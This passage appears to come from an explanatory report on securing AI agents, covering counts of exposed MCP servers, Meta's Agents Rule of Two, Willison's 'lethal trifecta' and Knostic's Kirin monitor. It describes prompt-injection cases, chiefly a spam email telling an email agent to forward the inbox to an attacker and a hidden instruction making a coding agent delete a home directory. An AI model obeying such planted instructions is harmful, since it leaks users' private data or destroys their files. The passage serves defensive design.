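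Later surveys gave very different totals, partly because they counted different things. In December 2025 the security company Bitsight reported roughly 1,000 servers with no authorization controls, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 servers by 6 May. Censys didn't limit its counts to servers without authentication. It had also started collecting the data only on 24 April, so some of the rise probably came from its scanners finding servers that were already online. Both companies point to the same weakness, that MCP doesn't require authentication.

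### The Rule of Two

Goldberg's account of the webinar recommends a simpler safeguard, the Agents Rule of Two, and credits it to Meta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) appeared on 31 October, less than two weeks before Goldberg's post. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
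- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta in turn credits two earlier ideas. A rule of the same name for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, warns developers against combining untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. The "lethal trifecta" described by the programmer Simon Willison is private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

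Meta's example is an agent that manages email. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the agent to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The developer can stop this by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, by denying it access to the real inbox, or by having a person check each draft before it is sent.

The rule is hard to combine with the "full data access" that Milovanovic suggested in May 2025. Full access counts as one of the two permitted properties. If the company's documents include emails from strangers, untrusted input counts as the other, so the agent can't send anything outside the company without supervision. That rules out an unsupervised agent that writes to customers, though an assistant that only answers its own user can still work if its answers can't contain EchoLeak-style links. So by November, Knostic was recommending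 a rule that excludes full access for many unsupervised agents.

Knostic applies the rule in Kirin, its product for securing coding agents. According to Goldberg, developers routinely give these agents all three properties. Kirin runs inside the developer's code editor, monitors the agent's actions and is meant to catch dangerous ones before they take effect. Goldberg gives no figures for how often it succeeds.

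Goldberg's version of the rule also differs from Meta's in its third property, which covers only the ability to communicate externally, as in Willison's trifecta, and not the ability to change things. If a hidden instruction made a coding agent erase a developer's home directory, the agent would have sent nothing out, so Goldberg's version would not forbid this combination of powers, while Meta's would. Goldberg does mention this kind of deletion as a danger, and separately recommends human approval for destructive operations. Knostic returned to the problem in February 2026 with a post on preventing destructive commands by OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers.

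Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that it doesn't deal with excessive permissions or an agent's own mistakes. It doesn't deal with mixed audiences either. If everything in Priya's sales report comes from trusted colleagues, her agent has only two of the three properties when it posts the summary, but the contractors still see the figures.
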